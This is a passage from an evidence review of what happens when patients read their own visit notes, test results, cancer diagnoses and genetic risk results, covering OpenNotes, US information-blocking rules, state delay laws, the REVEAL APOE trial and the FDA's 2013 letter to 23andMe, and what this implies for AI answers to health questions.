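| Patients will worry more | 88–92% | 50–58% | At most 8% of patients |
| Visits will take significantly longer | 58–71% | 21–32% | 0–5% of participating doctors |
| Doctors will spend more time writing notes | 58–65% | 34–46% | 0–21% of participating doctors |
| Doctors will write less candidly | 61–75% | 32–39% | 9–28% of participating doctors |

The comparison in the first row is not quite like for like, because a doctor who agreed that patients would worry more may have meant that some of them would. If 5% of readers worry, a doctor with a hundred readers has five worried patients and was right about those five. It would be a mistake to keep notes from the other 95 because of them. The predictions about workload are a fairer test, because the same doctors answered before and after about their own practice. They clearly overestimated the trouble.

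Doctors' predictions were most accurate about candour. In Boston, 33% expected to write less candidly, and 28% said afterwards that they had. Less candour does harm if it makes notes less useful to the next doctor, but Delbanco and colleagues could not judge its clinical effect because they did not examine the notes. Some changes may have been unnecessary. Several doctors replaced "obesity" with "body mass index" to avoid giving offence, but one patient who read "mildly obese" in their notes joined Weight Watchers and began to exercise daily.

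After a year, the doctors' beliefs still differed from what patients reported. At Geisinger, 42% of participating doctors still thought that reading notes had made their patients worry more. They had little evidence of how patients had reacted, since only 19% of surveyed readers had told their doctor that they had read a note, and at each site 30% or more of the doctors could not estimate how many patients had done so. Oken's doctors, who cited experience as their reason for not telling patients they had cancer, had a similar problem. The Geisinger doctors may also have remembered a few upset patients who never answered the survey.

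Of the 261 eligible doctors, 143 declined to take part, and their forecasts remain untested because the researchers never opened their notes to patients. Their patients may have been frailer or their notes blunter. Their fears were widespread. *Expectations of Patients and Physicians Regarding Patient-Accessible Medical Records* reported much the same gap between doctors and patients years before the trial. *Anticipated Benefits and Concerns of Sharing Hospital Outpatient Visit Notes With Patients* found that 82% of hospital doctors in the Netherlands preferred not to share notes, most often because they expected patients to be confused and anxious.

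### Who gets confused, and what they do about it

By 2014 the three health systems had opened the notes of nearly all their outpatient clinicians, including specialists, though individual clinicians could still opt out. This largely removes the objection that the doctors were enthusiasts. *OpenNotes After 7 Years* (Walker 2019) reports a 2017 survey of 22,947 patients who had read notes there. Only 3.3% were very confused by the notes, defined as at least 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, which leaves out people who were moderately confused. Only 4.8% were more worried. The response rate was 22%, even lower than in the trial.

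Among patients in fair or poor health, 9.1% were more worried after reading their notes, compared with 3.9% of those in better health. Sicker patients have more alarming notes to read, and the survey can't show whether they would have worried less if they hadn't read them.

Root, Oster and Jackson (2015), in *Characteristics of Patients Who Report Confusion After Reading Their Primary Care Clinic*, looked at who was confused in the original trial. Of 4,528 readers, 3% (roughly 136) reported confusion. Confused readers were more likely than others to be at least 70, unemployed, less educated or in poor health. They were also nearly five times as likely to worry more, and only about a third as likely to say that notes helped them understand their medical conditions.

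The 2017 survey does not show that less educated patients are better off without their notes. Among readers with no education beyond high school, 6% were very confused by their notes, compared with 2.7% of those with a master's or doctoral degree. But 65% of the less educated group rated notes very important for preparing for visits, compared with 46% of the more educated group. Withholding notes from less educated patients to prevent confusion would take away information that about ten people value for each one it kept from being very confused.

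OpenNotes' *Most patients understand visit notes* reports that 96% of 21,664 patients said they understood all or nearly all of a note. The analysis did not test whether they were right. For *Patients' perceptions of their doctors' notes and after-visit summaries*, Belyeu, Klein and colleagues (2017) had 27 patients with poorly controlled diabetes, at clinics for poorer people, read their latest notes. These patients found parts of the notes hard to understand. But according to *Open AI meets open notes*, patients misremember around half of what they hear in a visit, so a partly understood note may still be better than relying on memory, and perfect understanding is the wrong standard.

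The 851 patients who understood only some or little of their note most needed an explanation. Of these, 35% searched the internet, 27% asked a clinician and 7% asked a friend or relative. Another 27% got no help, according to MDedge. This was before chatbots could explain a note line by line.

In *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care*, 21% of 22,889 patients who read their notes thought they had found a mistake. Some of them will have been wrong, but patients are well placed to notice when a note names the wrong drug or the wrong knee.

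### Mental health and cancer

The OpenNotes trial provides little evidence about patients with severe mental illness. Harborview excluded 1,023 patients, mostly because of major mental illness or substance abuse, and doctors at the other two sites excluded 297 patients for their own reasons. Later studies provide some of the missing evidence, and their results are less reassuring.

Fagerlund, Bärkås and colleagues (2024), in *Experiences from patients in mental healthcare accessing their electronic health records*, surveyed 6,157 people in Estonia, Finland, Norway and Sweden who had recently had mental health care and could read their records online. Some 45% reported a very positive experience, but 29.5% reported a very negative one. About a third had taken offence at something in the record, and nearly half had found errors. About half of those who found errors or omissions did nothing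 about them.

These figures are far worse than those from the American surveys. Part of the difference may come from the method. The researchers recruited people through a link on the national portals, which may have attracted those with complaints, and many respondents had opened their records more than 20 times in a year, which gave them many chances to have a bad experience. But these factors are unlikely to account fully for a third of patients taking offence. Unlike an explanation of how antidepressants work, a psychiatric note contains a clinician's judgement of the patient's behaviour and character, which the patient may find insulting even if it is accurate.

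At least 69% of the respondents in each country also said that access had improved their trust in health professionals. In the 2017 American survey, 20% of patients with serious mental illness said that notes made them more likely to take their medicines, compared with 14% of patients without a mental health diagnosis. The patients with serious mental illness were less likely to read their notes (47% against 62%). Some patients avoid their notes deliberately. In *Reasons for Acceptance or Rejection of Online Record Access Among Patients*, people with severe mental illness said they feared that reading about their condition would bring them down again. When patients don't read their notes because they expect to be upset, the average effect on readers will seem milder than the effect of showing notes to everyone. This is a good reason to offer notes and let patients decide, much as Freedman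 proposed for diagnoses.

Psychiatric staff in Sweden saw few of the benefits they had expected from letting patients read their notes. Only 6% thought that patients who read their notes took better care of themselves, according to *Open Notes in Swedish Psychiatric Care (Part 2)*. But 41% said that no patient had ever talked to them about the content of the record, so they may have had as little to judge by as the doctors at Geisinger.

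*Patients, clinicians and open notes*, which argues against withholding notes, describes an American survey in which 4% of cancer patients found their notes confusing. Among oncology clinicians, 36% believed that their patients would find notes "more confusing than helpful". This comparison is stronger than the one about worry, because the clinicians were judging whether notes would confuse patients more than help them, not just predicting that some patients would be upset. In a Swedish study of cancer care, most doctors and nurses still believed that patients would find notes more confusing than helpful six years after the national system had launched.

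Clinicians may also have made the notes easier to read. *Open notes sounds great, but will a provider's documentation change?* reports that clinicians at one academic cancer centre wrote longer assessments and plans, in simpler language, once patients could see them. Any such change would partly explain the low rate of confusion, and older notes might have confused more patients.

### National schemes in Sweden and England

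Sweden began opening records to patients in 2012 and covered all 21 regions by 2018. More than 8 million people have used the service, in a country of 10 to 11 million, and 1.8 million used it in January 2025. *Evolving Perspectives on Patient-Accessible Electronic Health Records in Sweden* (Moll, Rexhepi and colleagues, 2026) compared national surveys from 2016 and 2022. The share of respondents who said the service helped them communicate with health professionals rose from 60% to 72%. The share who read their records because they doubted they had received the right care fell from 30% to 16%.

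Only about 1% of active users answered each survey, and the researchers recruited them after they had logged in, so anyone who had been upset and stopped using the service had no chance to reply. The usage figures are more convincing than the survey percentages, because so many people would be unlikely to keep returning if using the service usually distressed them. These figures don't rule out harm to some users.

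In the United States, clinicians have had to share notes with patients since April 2021, with some exceptions. In England, the contract for general practices has required them since October 2023 to show adults new entries by default, though practices have done this unevenly. Jones, Lazcoz and colleagues (2026) note in *Retired doctors as users of patient-facing electronic health records* that only about a third of practising GPs in an earlier English survey called online access a good idea. They surveyed 200 retired doctors in the UK and Spain, and 64% favoured it for all patients. Those who had read their own records had nearly five times the odds of supporting it. Reading their records may have changed their minds, or doctors who already liked the idea may have been more likely to read theirs.

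English patients have described one kind of harm that doesn't show up in average figures. In *Unintended consequences of patient online access to health records*, a patient looking online for blood test results found the words "urgent referral request: suspected breast cancer". Her consultation had not prepared her for this, and GPs and their staff had little idea whether such things happened to their patients. *Does Patient Access to Clinical Notes Change Documentation?*, a review, found no case of harm from shared notes, but this is limited reassurance because harm that staff don't hear about is unlikely to be reported in a journal.

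The problem here was mostly the consultation. A doctor who suspects cancer strongly enough to refer a patient urgently can tell her before she goes home. Hiding the referral from her would have delayed her distress until the hospital's letter came. Test results are harder to handle, because with immediate release a patient can see a result before any clinician does.

The benefits in England have not reached everyone equally. *Differences in Use of a Patient Portal Across Sociodemographic Groups* (KC and Laverty, 2024) covers 6,386 general practices between 2020 and 2022, before the new contract rule. Patients at practices in the most deprived areas viewed their records through the NHS App about a third less often than those in the least deprived areas.

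### Reading a note and asking an AI

Restrictions on AI health answers rest partly on the premise that lay people who read medical information on their own will often be confused or distressed by it. In these studies most patients were not, even though the doctors who predicted these reactions knew both medicine and their patients. An AI company doesn't know its users, so its predictions about how they will react deserve even less confidence.

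The studies provide almost no evidence about whether AI answers are correct. The doctor who writes a note has usually examined the patient, and the patient was in the room and can often tell when the note is wrong. A lay user who asks a chatbot about survival rates has neither safeguard. Notes also mostly repeat what the doctor has already said, while a chatbot may be the first to mention that a symptom could mean cancer. A user who learns this from a chatbot is more like the patient who found the referral than the average reader in Boston. Notes don't usually describe how to take an overdose or grow a pathogen, so evidence that they are safe doesn't apply to chatbot answers that do.

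Readers can ask a chatbot what a word means, which they can't do with a note. Suppose a man with pancreatic cancer shows his daughter a note that calls his tumour "borderline resectable". A chatbot could explain that the tumour touches major blood vessels, that surgeons may still be able to remove it, and that patients often have chemotherapy first. If it declined to explain to spare her feelings, she would still have the note, and might well take the phrase to mean that surgery was impossible.

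## Studies of patients who see test results before their doctor calls

Unlike most visit notes, a test result can be news to the patient. American hospitals used to hold back results they thought patients might misread or take badly, such as HIV tests, genetic tests for Huntington's disease and biopsies that might show cancer. A federal rule ended most of these delays in April 2021. Since then, many patients have opened a result before any clinician explained it, and researchers have asked them about the experience.

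### The rule on information blocking

The 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in 2016, prohibits information blocking, meaning practices likely to interfere with people's access to electronic health information. The rule that applies this to test results took effect on 5 April 2021. According to *FAQ Topics* (2021), guidance from ONC, the federal office for health information technology, providers need not release anything until someone asks for it, but they then have to respond promptly, and an unnecessary delay may count as blocking. Bhalla and colleagues (2026) note in *Patient Perspectives on Electronic Communication of Cancer Diagnoses* that penalties can reach $1 million per violation and that many health systems responded by releasing all results automatically.

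A clinician can still withhold a result under the rule's exception for preventing harm. But when patients ask for their own results, ONC requires the clinician who ordered the test to judge that withholding the result from that particular patient would substantially reduce a risk to someone's life or physical safety. A psychiatrist who believes that a suicidal patient might kill herself after reading a result may therefore be able to withhold it, but an oncologist who only expects a patient to be devastated may not. ONC also rules out a blanket delay of several days while clinicians check each result.

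When a patient's representative asks for the results, the standard is "substantial harm", which includes emotional and psychological harm, according to ONC's *In which patient access cases does the Preventing Harm Exception recognize*. When patients ask for their own results, the Preventing Harm Exception is narrower than therapeutic privilege, which also covers non-physical harm.

### What patients want when a result is ready

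*Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results* (Steitz, Turer and colleagues, 2023) reports a May 2022 survey of patients and carers at four American academic medical centres. Everyone contacted had used the online portal, and nearly all had opened test results there in the year after the rule took effect. Of the 8,139 who replied, 95.7% wanted to see results as soon as they were ready, even if their clinician had not yet looked at them. Among those whose own results had not been normal, the figure was 95.3%.

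Only 18.8% of those who received the survey answered it, and people who like the portal were probably more likely to reply. Even so, support from about 40% of those who didn't reply would be enough for a majority of everyone surveyed. The survey also left out people who never use a portal, which is a more serious limitation. The respondents had a median age of 64, 85% were White, and more than a third had a master's or doctoral degree. Three-quarters had had blood tests, so many of the abnormal results may have been no worse than slightly high cholesterol. We can't infer from near-unanimous support in this group how people feel about learning from a biopsy report that they have cancer.

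After looking at their results, 16.5% of people with abnormal results felt more worried than before, compared with 5.0% of people with normal results. But the survey had no comparison group of patients who heard an abnormal result from a doctor first, some of whom would also have worried, so it can't separate worry caused by the portal from worry caused by the result. Waiting is also unpleasant, and 45.9% of people who looked before a clinician contacted them said they were less worried afterwards.

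One remedy is to prepare patients before the test. About 92% of respondents said that a doctor or nurse had explained the reason for it. At two of the four centres, these patients worried less than the others, but the combined estimate was too imprecise to show an effect. Only 478 people had received no explanation, so the survey could easily have missed a real benefit. Explaining why a test was ordered also may not tell patients what the possible findings would mean.

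About 57% of respondents looked for more information after reading their results, and roughly 70% of those searched the internet. Most patients eventually heard from a clinician, but 13% said nobody ever contacted them about the result, so the portal was their only way to find out.

### How many look first, and how much they understand

The best national figures come from the National Cancer Institute's 2024 Health Information National Trends Survey. In *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals*, Richwine, Steitz and Everson (2026) analysed the answers of 6,045 adults who had had a test in the past year. They found that 58% had looked at a result in the portal before hearing about it from their clinician.

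Jemar Bather and colleagues used the same survey but counted only the 4,982 people who had been tested and whose clinicians had offered them online records. Of these, 68.6% had looked first, or roughly 120 million American adults. The figures are in Rutgers Bloustein School's *Lindenfeld et al. Find Most Patients View Test Results Before the Doctor* (2026). The two percentages differ mainly because the researchers counted different groups of people. Both come from the same survey, so neither independently confirms the other.

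Bather and colleagues also report how well those who looked first thought they had understood the results and what they meant for their care:

| Self-rated understanding | Share of those who looked first |
|---|---|
| Very well | 34.9% |
| Well | 31.7% |
| Fairly well | 26.8% |
| Poorly | 6.6% |

Richwine and colleagues count people who answered "fairly well" as not having understood their test results, which leaves about two-thirds who did. They contrast this with the 89% of portal users who found information in the portal easy to understand, but that 89% includes people who found it only "somewhat" easy. If "fairly well" also counted as understanding, the figure for test results would be about 93% and the gap would disappear. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that test results are harder to understand than the rest of the record, though they may well be.

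All of these ratings are subjective, and people who misread a result can still feel sure they understood it. Novant Health's *When test results outpace care* (2026), a policy paper from a hospital network in the Carolinas, describes a child's blood test with three values flagged as abnormal. The doctor's note called the cholesterol panel excellent, since the total was high only because of the "good" cholesterol. A parent who saw the flags and concluded that the child was ill might have rated their own understanding highly.

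Comfort with technology made more difference than education to how well patients said they understood their results. Of those most at ease with digital tools, 77% said they understood well or very well, compared with 53% of those least at ease. Differences by education were small enough to be due to chance. But only 31% of patients who had not finished high school looked at their results before their doctor called, compared with 71% of college graduates, and the less educated patients who did look may have been unusually confident. Good communication by clinicians was also associated with better comprehension. 2 Minute Medicine's *Many patients using patient portals may not fully understand results* (2026) reports that Bather and colleagues found a prevalence ratio of 0.50, which suggests that poor comprehension was about half as common among patients whose clinicians communicated well.

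Someone whose phone announces a new result may open it because they can't bear not knowing, and may still wish it had arrived after the doctor's call. The high rate of looking first is therefore weaker evidence that patients strongly prefer immediate release than Richwine and colleagues take it to be. Only 28% of patients said that anyone had let them choose whether to see results before talking to their clinician. Patients with a recent cancer diagnosis were no more likely than others to have had that choice, although they have the most obvious use for it.

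### Learning of cancer from a portal

Bhalla and colleagues studied how patients learn they have cancer, the news that worries doctors most. In January 2025 they surveyed English-speaking patients whose cancer had been diagnosed between 2019 and 2023 at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center's cancer centre in Dallas. They sent 14,561 surveys and received 2,412 replies (17%), disproportionately from older, White and married patients. Most respondents (84%) had first heard the diagnosis from their clinical team, while 170 (7%) had learned it from the patient portal.

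Of those 170, 59% were alone when they opened the result, according to AuntMinnie's *Growing number of patients getting cancer diagnosis from portal access*. Only 14% had discussed it with their clinical team within a day, rising to 45% within three days and 78% within a week.

When asked how they would want to hear about a new or recurrent cancer, 75% of all respondents chose a clinician and 23% chose the portal. UT Southwestern's *Should patients learn they have cancer from an online portal?* (2026) describes this as an overwhelming preference. But among patients who had learned of their cancer from the portal, 54% would choose it again and 42% would rather hear from a clinician. Experience may have shown some of them that the portal was tolerable. It is at least as likely that people who open results quickly already preferred to find out that way. If so, their answers are weak evidence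 of how everyone else would cope.

These percentages imply that about 70 people in the sample learned of their cancer through the portal and would prefer to hear from a clinician next time, while about 380 heard from a clinician and would prefer the portal. Any single rule would therefore give many patients the news in a way they don't want. It is worse for a patient to read the result alone without wanting to, because they may remember that evening for years, whereas a patient who would rather have read it at home has lost some privacy or a few days.

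The 75% who prefer a clinician and the 96% who told Steitz and colleagues that they wanted results immediately differ partly because one survey was about cancer and the other mostly about blood tests. The questions also differed. Steitz and colleagues asked whether patients wanted to see results before their clinician had reviewed them, which implies that the alternative is to wait, while Bhalla and colleagues asked who or what should deliver the news. A patient can want her doctor to phone today and still want to read the result now if the doctor can't phone until Thursday. The *Scoping Review* by the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which examined 125 studies of portal results, supports this reading. It found that many patients prefer to discuss results with a clinician but accept the portal when the conversation would come later.

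### The proposal to count emotional harm

Novant Health wants the federal government to change the rule. Its paper opens with Minnie Hughes, whose breast biopsy result appeared in her portal on a Saturday during a family holiday. She couldn't understand the report, so she texted it to her niece, a nurse, who phoned at once and told her she had cancer. Her siblings asked what stage it was, and she didn't know. Hughes says that hearing the news from a doctor would not have changed her emotions, but that she would have had somebody to talk to.

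Novant proposes to widen the exception for preventing harm to cover psychological, mental and emotional harm. It would also let clinicians and health systems delay the electronic release of results for up to 72 hours, unless the patient opts out. AMGA, an association of medical groups, has asked for much the same, but would allow the wider exception only where a clinician has made an individual judgement about the patient.

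Without a threshold, an exception for emotional harm would cover nearly every cancer diagnosis, because almost anyone who learns that they have cancer suffers emotionally. If the clinician has to predict which patients will suffer unusually badly, Buchanan's objection applies again, and the doctors in the OpenNotes trial gave little reason to trust such predictions. A better argument for a delay, which doesn't require predictions about individual patients, is that bad news is usually easier to take from someone who can answer questions, and a short wait makes that possible.

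A 72-hour delay may be too short. In the Dallas survey, 55% of the patients who learned of their cancer from the portal had not discussed it with their clinical team within three days. If clinicians kept to that pace, more than half of such patients would still read the result alone after waiting three days. Clinicians might call sooner if they knew when the result would appear. Hughes's Saturday result would have stayed hidden until Tuesday, giving her doctor all of Monday to call.

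AHRQ found very little data on how often the immediate release of test results leads to adverse outcomes, and the experts it interviewed knew of only a few cases. One recalled a single complaint reaching senior staff in more than two years. Others worried about patients who leave the emergency department after seeing one reassuring result, or who cancel a genetics appointment because they think the summary covers everything. Both involve false reassurance, which a wider exception for emotional harm would not address. As with shared notes, the small number of recorded cases is only limited evidence that serious harm is rare.

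Clinicians have a legitimate complaint about workload. AHRQ describes a study of more than 3 million test results in which the number of messages patients sent after viewing their results doubled once the hospital began releasing results immediately. Message counts hardly changed in the OpenNotes trial, where patients could read their doctors' visit notes, so new results seem to prompt questions that visit notes do not. Delaying a result would postpone some of these messages and prevent others, but a doctor who phones the patient instead has to find time for the call.

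### Access on request without automatic release

Three researchers linked to OpenNotes had already suggested letting patients control when and how they hear about new results. In *A new cancer diagnosis is never good* (2026), a response to the Dallas survey, Rosenbloom, Steitz and DesRoches point out that the Cures Act removes barriers to information that patients ask for, but doesn't require hospitals to push every result to every patient. They accept that automatic release and repeated notifications can create urgency and anxiety, but they oppose a universal delay because it would reduce patients' autonomy and could lead to missed follow-up.

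All three worked on the 2023 survey that found strong support for immediate access, so they are not neutral. But they are right about the law, and the distinction resolves much of Novant's complaint. Novant writes that the law requires hospitals to release results to patients immediately. Many hospitals do this, but ONC does not say they must. A hospital could leave the result in the record, where anyone who looks will find it, without sending an alert at nine on a Saturday evening.

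According to AHRQ, one academic medical centre stopped notifying patients of new results unless they asked for notifications, and within a month 42% had turned them back on. The rest may have preferred not to be notified, though some probably never found the setting, which one expert described as about three menu layers deep in a phone app.

Even this would not have fully protected Hughes. Staff had told her that the result would probably appear in the portal before the call, and that she could open it or wait. She opened it expecting good news, because she was fit and had no family history of cancer. Patients who make that choice don't yet know what the result will say. Still, it is hard to see how anyone else could have made a better choice for her without also deciding for the many patients who would rather know.

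Hospitals can let patients choose how long to delay their results, as a Dutch hospital did by letting them register their preferences in its portal (Hulter, Langendoen and colleagues, 2023, *Patients’ choices regarding online access to laboratory, radiology and pathology test results*). *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* summarises a study in which most Dutch users chose a one-day delay for laboratory results. Some later shortened it because they valued the time to prepare for appointments, while people who had chosen longer delays said the information was hard to understand or lacked detail. A clear explanation might have helped those people more than a delay. American hospitals may also hold a result when the patient asks them to, but Richwine and colleagues say that most record systems don't routinely let patients set the timing for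 particular tests.

### State laws that delay sensitive results

Several states have allowed delays in releasing test results without waiting for a federal change. HealthDay's *Most patients want docs to break cancer news directly* (2026) names California, Kentucky and Texas, and Virginia joined them in April 2026. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 922*, in force since September 2025, bars anyone from disclosing a sensitive result electronically before the third day after it is final. The law covers pathology and radiology reports with "a reasonable likelihood of showing a finding of malignancy", and any test that may reveal a genetic marker. It makes no exception for patients who want the result sooner, but a doctor can still phone them with it.

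Virginia's law delays the same kinds of result for 72 hours but is more flexible. Under the Code of Virginia's *Disclosure of laboratory test results* (2026), a hospital may release a result early if the patient asks for it, if early release is in the patient's best interest, or if the record system can't hold that result without delaying others. Neither state penalises noncompliance, so hospitals there could probably keep releasing all results immediately.

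Both laws apply to certain kinds of test, whatever the result, because if hospitals delayed only the results that showed cancer, every patient whose biopsy result was late would know why. So a woman whose biopsy is clear must wait as long as one whose biopsy shows cancer, which means up to three more days of fear with no benefit to her. Advocates of these laws rarely consider this harm. In Virginia, patients can at least ask for an early release.

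Amanda Whatley's case moved Virginia's legislators. Royal Examiner's *Bill to Ensure Lab Test Results Are Delivered* reports that she told them she had learned from an app that her daughter was dying of leukaemia. If she was acting as her daughter's representative when she saw the result, the federal exception might already have allowed a clinician to withhold it, since emotional harm can count in such cases. But someone would have had to decide to withhold this family's result before she saw it.

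Colorado's Senate voted 29 to 5 for a similar bill, which would delay cancer-related results for three business days unless the patient or provider wanted them sooner. At the House committee hearing in May 2026, the state's medical and oncology societies supported the bill and four people speaking for themselves opposed it (Colorado General Assembly, *Bill Summary For SB26-162*, 2026). The committee then postponed the bill. Four witnesses can't represent the state's patients, but AHRQ found the same division in the research, with clinicians more inclined than patients to restrict the release of certain results.

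### The days between the result and the call

Many patients spend hours or days with a test result that nobody has explained to them. Suppose the report on the father's pancreatic biopsy reaches his portal on a Friday evening and reads "moderately differentiated ductal adenocarcinoma". He and his daughter can guess that this is bad, but they may take "moderately" to mean that the cancer is not very advanced, when it only describes how different the cells look from normal ones under a microscope. A chatbot could correct the mistake in one sentence and help them write down questions for Monday. Bhalla and colleagues suggest building such help into the portal, including plain-language summaries of reports written by AI.

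A chatbot could also make things worse. It might guess at a stage that the biopsy can't establish, or give survival figures for a different type of tumour. Novant describes patients who read that a tumour has shrunk slightly and take it as good news, when the change may mean nothing clinically. If a chatbot encourages that hope, the oncologist then has to disappoint the patient. Novant's clinicians say they already spend time correcting what patients have read from general-purpose AI, but the paper gives no figures for how often this happens or how many patients arrive better informed.

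If a chatbot refused to explain a test result, the family would still have the alarming words, as they would with a doctor's note. Distress is a stronger reason to refuse when the words are so technical that the reader hasn't understood them. Hughes learned that she had cancer from her niece, a nurse. If she had pasted the report into a chatbot instead, she would have learned it from the chatbot. It could first have asked whether she wanted to go through the report now or wait for her doctor, much as Freedman proposed for doctors. If it had refused, she could still have texted her niece, but most patients don't have a nurse in the family.

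## Trials of telling people their genetic risks

The surveys of patients who read their own test results couldn't show how many of the worried patients would have worried anyway. To find out, researchers would have to give alarming results to some people chosen at random and withhold them from others. Withholding a biopsy result would be unethical, because patients need it to get treatment. Withholding the result of a test for a gene that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease was easier to justify, since in the early 2000s nobody could use the result to prevent the disease.

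In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered the genetic testing company 23andMe to stop marketing its health reports, a rare example of a regulator restricting lay people's access to medical explanations. The FDA later allowed many of the reports back on the market under conditions.

### The REVEAL trial

Everyone inherits two copies of the APOE gene. In White populations, one copy of the ε4 version raises the risk of Alzheimer's two- to threefold, and two copies raise it at least fifteenfold. Still, many carriers never develop the disease. Experts advised against testing healthy people, largely because they feared the emotional effect.

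Green, Roberts and colleagues (2009), in *Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease*, tested that fear in the REVEAL trial. They recruited 162 healthy adults who each had a parent with Alzheimer's, and randomly assigned 111 to learn their APOE result and 51 not to. Before the blood test, everyone attended a 90-minute session in which a genetic counsellor explained what the test could and couldn't show. Afterwards the counsellor showed each person a chart of the risk for people of their sex with an affected parent. The first group also learned which versions of the gene they had and how this changed their risk. Their estimated lifetime risks ranged from 13% to 57%.

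The researchers measured anxiety, depression and distress about the test over the following year. Higher scores are worse.

| Average score | Not told | Told they carry ε4 | Told they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety at 12 months (0–63) | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Depression at 12 months (0–60) | 8.0 | 8.3 | 8.5 |
| Test-related distress at 6 weeks (0–75) | 6.7 | 9.4 | 5.2 |
| Test-related distress at 12 months (0–75) | 7.7 | 8.5 | 5.1 |

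Moderate anxiety starts at a score of 16, and distress may be significant from about 20, so all these averages are low. Carriers were somewhat more distressed than the untold group at six weeks, though the difference could be due to chance. At that stage, the trial was too small to rule out a 5-point difference, which Green and colleagues had defined as clinically meaningful. By six months the difference had disappeared. The 53 carriers were more likely than the others to say that learning their result had affected them badly, but no less likely than non-carriers to say they would take the test again.

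Some of the people who were not told their result resented this enough to leave the study. In that group 16% withdrew, compared with 5% of those who were told. Researchers who study disclosure seldom count the frustration of being refused as a harm.

### Who was left out, and what the averages could hide

An average can stay low while a few people suffer badly. If one carrier in ten had become 15 points more anxious, the carriers' average would have risen by only 1.5 points, which is within the trial's margin of error. Counsellors also interviewed anyone whose anxiety or depression score passed 16 or rose by more than 15. Six of the 53 carriers and seven of the other 109 participants met one of these criteria. The rate among carriers was nearly twice as high, but the numbers are small, and all 13 people blamed something other than their genetic result, such as a family illness or trouble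 at work.

A smaller study suggests that for some carriers the bad feelings last longer than REVEAL's averages imply. Romero and colleagues, whose results are included in the systematic review *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer’s disease biomarkers*, asked people how they felt after learning their APOE result. After one month, eight of 27 carriers said they felt depressed, and after ten months four still did. None of the non-carriers did at any point. However, feeling depressed is much less serious than having clinical depression, and the study had no comparison group of people who weren't told their result.

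The review also describes interviews with REVEAL participants in which four of 17 carriers said they were relieved because they had expected a higher risk. People with a parent who has Alzheimer's are often frightened before anyone tests them. A doctor who withholds a result to spare them worry may leave them with an exaggerated fear.

REVEAL's participants were not typical patients. The researchers interviewed 301 people by phone, and 130 chose to drop out before randomisation. The trial also excluded people with high anxiety or depression scores, whom a cautious doctor would worry about most. Green and colleagues found that participants with more anxiety or depression at the start also had more afterwards. Later REVEAL trials tried shorter education and results by phone, but *Associations between self-referral and health behavior responses to genetic risk information* shows that they kept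 similar exclusions.

Counselling has become less elaborate since then. Bradbury, Egleston and colleagues (2025), in *CONNECT 4 APOE*, compared telling people aged 60 to 75 their result by phone and by video. *CONNECT4 APOE*, the abstract with the trial's main results, reports that 598 people took part and that the two methods had similar effects. Everyone learned their result from a genetic counsellor, so the trial can't show what happens when people read it alone. The result also matters more than it did in 2009. Patients deciding whether to take one of the new Alzheimer's drugs have a medical reason to know it, because ε4 carriers are at higher risk of side effects.

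Questionnaires about distress may miss other kinds of harm. *Disclosure of Genetic Risk Factors for Alzheimer’s Disease to Cognitively Healthy Individuals*, a review, describes research in which learning an APOE result made people judge their own memory more harshly and perform worse on memory tests. If a healthy carrier starts to treat every forgotten name as a symptom, the information has harmed them even if their anxiety score hasn't changed. These findings are probably the best evidence in the APOE research against telling people their results casually, and they are also a reason to explain to healthy carriers that most forgetfulness means nothing.

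### What people did with the information

Carriers could do little to prevent Alzheimer's, but they could prepare for needing care. *Genetic Testing For Alzheimer's Disease And Its Impact On Insurance Purchasing Behavior* (Zick, Mathews and colleagues, 2005) followed 148 REVEAL participants for a year. Almost 17% of carriers changed their long-term care insurance, compared with about 2% of non-carriers and 4% of people who were not told. That was roughly eight carriers and three other people, and Zick and colleagues call the finding only suggestive. In a later study by Donald Taylor and colleagues, reported in The Wilson Quarterly (2010), people who learned that they had a higher-risk genotype were 2.3 times as likely to acquire long-term care insurance.

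This seems to benefit the carrier, and it is the sort of planning Goldman had in mind when he denied that patients value only their health. But if many carriers buy cover and insurers don't know who they are, premiums may rise for everyone else. Insurers can also use genetic results against carriers, because the federal law on genetic discrimination covers health insurers and employers with at least 15 employees, but not life, disability or long-term care insurance. People considering a test would benefit from knowing this beforehand, and a chatbot could easily tell them.

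REVEAL tested one gene in people with a family history. Commercial genome scans covered many diseases, and most customers had no particular reason to expect bad news. Cynthia Bloss and colleagues published the best-known study of these scans in 2011. They enrolled more than 3,000 adults, mostly through health and technology companies, and offered them a subsidised test from Navigenics. A little over 2,000 answered a follow-up survey after about three months. On average, their anxiety, fat intake and exercise had not changed.

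*Impact of direct-to-consumer genomic testing at long term follow-up* (2013) found much the same results a year after the test. By then only 1,325 people, fewer than half of those who enrolled, were still responding, and people upset by their results may have been more likely to drop out. The study also had no untested comparison group. Even so, it would probably have detected a large rise in anxiety among those who stayed.

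Companies had promoted genome scans as a way to prevent disease, but people who learned their risks mostly kept the same diet and exercise habits. This weakens the case for the tests as much as the lack of anxiety strengthens it. Some surveys seem to contradict the finding on habits. In one listed in *Behavioural changes, sharing behaviour and psychological responses*, a systematic review, 27.3% of customers said they had changed some health behaviour because of their results. But customers asked to recall improvements may exaggerate them, whereas Bloss and colleagues compared people's answers before and after the test. In that survey of customers, 15% also reported less anxiety about their health and 1.6% reported more.

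### The FDA's order to 23andMe

On 22 November 2013 the FDA sent 23andMe a warning letter, published as *23andMe, Inc. 11/22/13* (2013). The company was selling a saliva test with reports on 254 diseases and conditions. The FDA considered the test a medical device and ordered the company to stop marketing it until the agency authorised it.

The letter describes harms from wrong results and from customers acting on results alone. A woman wrongly told that she had a dangerous BRCA variant, which greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, might have her breasts removed unnecessarily. A woman with a false all-clear might ignore a real risk. Someone told that they were unusually sensitive to warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, might change their dose without a doctor and suffer a clot or a bleed. The FDA also complained that after more than five years of sales, more than 14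 meetings and hundreds of emails, the company had not shown that its tests worked. 23andMe (2013) conceded that it had not met the agency's expectations on timing and communication. It then stopped giving new customers health reports and offered them only ancestry information and raw genetic data, according to Alzforum's *Mail-In Genome Tests*.

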